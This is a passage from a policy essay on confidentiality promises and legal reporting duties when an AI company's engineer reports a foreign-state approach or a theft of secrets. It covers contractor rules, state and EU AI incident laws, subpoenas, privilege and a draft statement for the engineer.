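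A contract could set a fixed payment for dismissing an engineer in breach of the promise. The engineer would not have to prove the exact loss, and managers would know the amount in advance. In the earlier reputation example, breaking a promise saved the company 50 and had an expected cost of 45, so the company gained by breaking it. If the contract added a payment of 20, and the engineer had a 50% chance of collecting it, the expected cost would rise to 55, and the company would do better to keep the promise. California courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that bears no reasonable relation to the harm the parties expected, so the company cannot choose an arbitrarily large one. The company might also have to pay someone it had good reason to distrust, unless the contract excludes deliberate lies and knowing sales of secrets.

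Continued pay and vesting during a review would protect the engineer without affecting the security team's control over access. Vesting matters because much of an AI engineer's pay may come from shares earned over several years, so an unpaid suspension could cost the engineer more than lost salary. The company would sometimes pay people who turned out to have sold secrets. It could limit this cost by finishing reviews quickly and giving employees who come forward useful work elsewhere during them. Security staff might object that they need to stop payments when they find strong evidence that an employee sold secrets, and the contract could allow that after a hearing.

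The company could limit emergency suspensions of access to 14 days unless a separate panel extended them. The panel could include a senior engineer, a lawyer and someone with counterintelligence experience, none of whom manages the employee who made the report. Its members would need permission to see sensitive evidence, so more people would learn about the case, and they might restore access too soon. Requiring a written reason for each extension would leave room for judgment while making it harder to forget about an engineer whose case had become inconvenient. The panel could not override an export rule.

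An outside receiver would give the engineer independent proof of what they reported and when. NASA is the outside receiver for American pilots. A private receiver would cost money and could delay an urgent warning. It might also weaken the engineer's legal position, because Section 1102.5 protects reports to the government and to certain people inside the company, and a private receiver may be neither. The company could solve this by agreeing in writing to treat a report to the receiver as a report to its own security team. Security staff would also want to hear about urgent threats within hours.

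The company could also commit to having an outside reviewer publish, each year, how many employees who reported approaches or pressure kept their jobs and access. If it had only two or three cases, it might have to combine several years to avoid identifying anyone. Security staff could object that a foreign service would learn how many of its approaches had failed, though a total covering every country and type of contact would reveal little. Managers might also become reluctant to dismiss an employee who had reported but deserved dismissal, because the figures would look worse. The reviewer could reduce that pressure by counting dismissals for proven lies or deliberately selling information separately.

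## Confidentiality promises and duties to inform the government

An AI company can sign a contract to keep paying an engineer who reports a threat, but a contract cannot release it from a legal duty to inform the government. Some laws require companies to report certain events unprompted, and courts and investigators can demand company records. The company can firmly promise to keep an engineer's name to itself only where the law leaves disclosure up to the company. An engineer with a parent abroad may care more about confidentiality than about the job, because word of the report could reach the foreign state.

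### Reports the law requires

No general American law requires a private company to tell the government that a foreign state has approached one of its engineers. The main exception is for contractors cleared to handle classified information. *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires them to report any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit an employee with a clearance, so they must report an approach even if the employee turned it down.

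Contractors must also promptly send the FBI a written report of actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their locations. This duty also covers uncleared staff, so an AI company with a classified contract might have to report an uncleared engineer who passed on files from a commercial project.

Other parts of the rule leave a cleared engineer with very little privacy. If the engineer asks to give up classified work because of a threat, the contractor must report the request and the reason. If an investigation finds that classified information was lost, the final report must include the full name and social security number of whoever was mainly responsible, and any disciplinary action taken. An employee may also be unable to sue for defamation over an unfair report, because courts have protected contractors that make required reports.

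The same rule limits no-fault promises. It requires cleared employees to report foreign contacts, and it requires contractors to have a graduated scale of administrative and disciplinary actions for employees who break the rule. A contractor therefore cannot promise that a late report will have no consequences. It can probably make the first step on the scale mild, such as retraining for someone who came forward unprompted.

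State AI laws require much less. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents." Theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury," so developers do not have to report an approach to an employee, or a theft that has not yet led to physical harm, under this law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

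An earlier version of New York's law covered more incidents. The National Law Review listed theft of model weights and unauthorized access to them among the safety incidents in that version. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explained that an incident required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened yet. The final version makes it easier for a company to keep an employee's confession private. It also means the state may not learn of a theft until someone has used the stolen model to injure people.

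The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even if nobody has been hurt. A foreign state's approach to an employee does not trigger a report by itself. But if the company later reports a serious incident, it should include any related pattern of near misses, which could reveal an earlier approach.

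| Rule | Does an approach trigger a report? | Does a theft? | Deadline | Must the report name the employee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractors | Yes, if the employee has a clearance | Yes, if it involves classified information or possible espionage | Promptly | Yes, if the employee was mainly responsible for a loss of classified information |
| SB 53 | No | Only if it leads to death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
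| RAISE Act | No | Only if it leads to death or injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| EU code | No | Yes, if someone takes model weights or causes another serious breach | 5 days | No |

A report can identify someone without naming them. The EU code calls for the chain of events that led to the incident, and "an engineer sent the file to a consultancy" may identify the engineer to anyone who knows the team. Companies must keep their records of the incident for at least five years, so they cannot promise to delete them. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws but may pass them to other government bodies.

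The European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure the company, but it doesn't protect the engineer who sent the file.

### Silence and concealment

A company does not usually commit the federal crime of misprision just by keeping an employee's confession private. The offense applies to someone who knows that another person has committed a federal felony, conceals it and does not promptly report it. Courts generally require an active step to hide the felony, such as destroying evidence or lying to investigators.

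The engineer who answered two harmless questions from public sources has probably not committed a felony, so the company would have no felony to conceal. If the engineer had knowingly sent a foreign state a protected file, the company could usually stay silent without committing misprision, unless another law required a report. But a security manager who deleted the engineer's messages, or told an FBI agent that no file had left the company, would face a serious risk of prosecution.

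A company can promise not to volunteer an engineer's name, but it should never promise to deny that a report exists or to remove every trace of it.

### Demands the company cannot refuse

Federal prosecutors can demand the security team's notes with a grand jury subpoena, and agents can seize them with a search warrant approved by a judge. A promise of confidentiality to the engineer is no defense against either, though the company can ask a judge to narrow a subpoena that is too broad.

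The company can usually tell the engineer about a grand jury subpoena, because the federal secrecy rules do not bind witnesses. But if the company provides email or another communications service, a judge can forbid it to reveal that the government has demanded a user's records. Prosecutors may also just ask the company to stay quiet. A company that has promised to inform the engineer whenever the law allows would have to refuse that request, even if its security team wanted to help.

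The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. It most often sends these letters to telephone and internet companies to request limited records, such as a customer's name and billing history. It can also send them to banks and credit agencies. The FBI could not use one to get the content of the engineer's messages or the engineer's statement to the security team, so it would be more likely to send one to the engineer's phone company or bank than to the employer.

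A national security letter can come with an order not to reveal it if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The recipient may tell its lawyer and the staff it needs to comply, and can challenge the order in court. An AI company that runs a communications service could receive a letter about one of its own engineers and be barred from telling that engineer. If the company had promised always to tell employees about such requests, the law may force it to break that promise.

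A company can reduce what it has to hand over by writing down only what it needs and storing the engineer's name separately from the account of the contact. Unlike NASA, it cannot discard the name, and it must not start destroying records once it expects an investigation.

### Telling the government by choice

When a foreign state approaches an engineer who has no security clearance, the company can usually choose whether to inform the FBI. It has strong reasons to do so. The company may have seen a fake consultancy only once, while the FBI may know that the consultancy has contacted engineers at several other companies. Investigators can trace any payment, warn other targets and perhaps identify the intelligence officer behind the approach. They can also offer some protection to a threatened relative who lives in the United States, which a corporate security team is poorly equipped to do.

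After the China Initiative, the engineer may see the FBI as another danger, and may also worry that the foreign state will learn of the report. That worry has some basis. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on more than 21 million people. Such records can include a person's relatives and foreign contacts. The theft does not show how often reports to the FBI leak, but even a small risk may keep an engineer silent if a parent could be harmed.

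The company can often give the FBI the consultancy's name, website and payment details without identifying the engineer. This helps other targets and does little harm, but investigators can't question the person who knows most. If the recruiter used a particular email address or cover story with only one engineer, the FBI could also work out who it was. To arrange closer cooperation, the engineer's own lawyer could first ask the FBI what it would offer, without naming the client.

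### Government help with vetting

Companies' voluntary cooperation with the government may become more routine. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and "assisting with personnel vetting." The memorandum does not require any company to take part.

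Just Security presents help with vetting as a way for companies to keep employing foreign researchers safely. It proposes light checks for most staff and much closer scrutiny for the few who could move model weights. The government would keep sensitive counterintelligence information and send the company a recommendation about an employee's access.

This could help companies avoid a problem with California law. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the job candidate.

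Lyons's concern is reasonable, since such an assessment could reveal how an agency knows that a consultancy is fake. But the engineer would lose the chance to correct a mistake. Suppose the engineer reports the client's remark about the parent, and six months later a government adviser recommends against giving the engineer access to a new model. The recommendation might be based on the engineer's own report, a separate warning about the client, or confusion with someone of the same name, and the engineer and the company might have no way to find out which. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

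A company that joins such a partnership should decide beforehand whether it will give the vetting agency information from no-fault disclosures. Sharing it would make the assessment more accurate, but it would also put a confidential report in a government file on the engineer, so staff need to know the company's policy before they report. A company could reasonably keep disclosures out of routine vetting and ask for the engineer's consent when it wants government advice about a particular threat.

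### When naming an employee helps the company

A company whose employee steals its secrets is usually a victim, but it may also have broken the law. If the employee gave controlled technology to a foreign client, the company might face questions about its export controls. Sanctions can apply even without fault. Morgan Lewis' *Managing Insider Threats and Fake Remote Worker Risks* (2026) warns that a company can violate US sanctions on North Korea by employing a North Korean worker whose identity it did not know. The law firm advises companies to consider whether to disclose such violations voluntarily.

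A company can reduce its penalty by disclosing a violation, but under the Justice Department's general policies on corporate crime, it has to provide the facts about the individuals involved to get credit for cooperation. Suppose a company learns of an export violation involving an engineer. It expects a fine of 100 if investigators discover the violation and thinks there is a 30% chance that they will, so its expected fine is 30. Reporting the violation and naming the engineer would lower the expected fine to 10, but would expose the engineer to the risk of prosecution.

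The antitrust leniency policy reduces this conflict by protecting cooperating employees as well as the company. An employer negotiating over exports or sanctions cannot count on a similar arrangement, though it can ask prosecutors for one. It could at least promise that if it names an employee to the government, it will also say that the employee came forward voluntarily. That statement would place almost no burden on the company and might influence a prosecutor's decision.

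There is a good case for requiring companies to identify individuals. Otherwise executives could commit crimes, let shareholders pay the fine and keep their jobs. That case is weaker when the individual is an engineer whom a foreign state deceived or threatened, and whose own report allowed the company to seek leniency.

### Whose lawyer is in the room

An engineer might think it safer to talk to the company's lawyers than to its security team. The leading case on whether such conversations are confidential is *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981. Upjohn, a drug company, suspected that its foreign subsidiaries had made improper payments to officials. Its chief lawyer sent questionnaires to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and other employees. The company then voluntarily reported some of the payments to the government, and the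 IRS demanded the questionnaires.

The Court held that attorney-client privilege could protect what employees told the company's lawyers so that the lawyers could advise the company. But the privilege belongs to the company, so its managers can waive it and disclose the conversation to prosecutors even if the employee objects. The privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so investigators could still ask the engineer, the client or a colleague what happened.

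Company lawyers therefore usually begin an interview with an Upjohn warning. They explain that they represent the company, and that the company alone may decide to share what the employee tells them. A frightened engineer may hear this as a formality. The warning would be clearer if they added, "If your interests differ from the company's, we cannot advise you."

Under Justice Department policy, a company can get credit for cooperating without waiving privilege, but this gives the engineer little protection because the company can still disclose the facts it learned. A conversation with the security team may not be privileged unless the team is working for the company's lawyers. Only the engineer's own lawyer owes the engineer a duty of loyalty.

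### A short statement for the engineer

The company could give the engineer a statement like this before asking for any details:

> Security staff and company lawyers who need to act on your report will know your name. We will not give it to your manager or colleagues. We may warn them, other companies or the government about the person who contacted you. We will not name you in these warnings, but someone might still guess who you are. We will give the government your name without your consent only if the law requires it, if someone's life is in danger, or if protected information has left the company. We will tell you first unless the law forbids it. We cannot promise that the government will keep your name secret or decide not to prosecute you. Our lawyers represent the company, which may share what you tell them. You may speak to your own lawyer, at our expense, before you give us any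 details.

The statement works well if the engineer has no clearance and has only received the consultancy's offer. The company can warn the FBI about the consultancy without naming the engineer. If an FBI agent asks for the name without a legal order, the company must refuse or get the engineer's consent.

The statement is true but misleading for a cleared engineer. "Only if the law requires it" sounds like a rare exception, but the contractor rule requires the company to report any suspicious contact. The company should tell cleared staff that it will have to report the approach.

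The client's mention of the parent shows a bigger flaw. He said only that he hoped the parent was keeping well, but the company could decide from this that a life was in danger and call the FBI. The engineer might believe the call would make things worse, and probably knows more than the company does about how officials at home treat families. When only the engineer or the engineer's relatives are in danger, the company should leave the decision to the engineer, but still report the client's details without naming the engineer.

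The company might also want to move the engineer to another project, which the manager would notice. It can decline to explain the move, but it should not invent a reason that the engineer would have to repeat.

If the engineer has already passed on information, whether the company names them to the FBI depends on what they shared. The two answers from public sources contained nothing protected, so the company would keep the engineer's name confidential. But "protected information" could also include which team works on which model, and naming someone to the FBI over that would discourage many useful reports. A narrower exception to confidentiality would cover only the loss of model weights, unreleased models or source code, where investigators may need to question the engineer quickly to limit the damage.

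With these changes, the middle of the statement would read:

> We will give the government your name without your consent only if the law requires it, if the life of someone other than you or your relatives is in danger, or if model weights, an unreleased model or source code has left the company. If you have a security clearance, the law requires us to report this contact. We will tell you before we share your name unless the law forbids it.

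Security staff could fairly object to the last sentence, because it would require them to warn the engineer before calling the FBI even if they had evidence that the engineer was lying to protect a foreign officer. The company could reserve the right to delay the warning in such a case for up to 30 days with an outside reviewer's approval, but it would have to include that in the statement too.

An engineer who has sent model weights to the client would learn from this statement that the company may report them by name. Some engineers would then say nothing. A vaguer promise might draw out more confessions at first, but the engineer would be giving up evidence without understanding the risk, much as Clayton Lonetree did after a promise of confidentiality. The offer of a lawyer gives the engineer a safer way to start disclosing.
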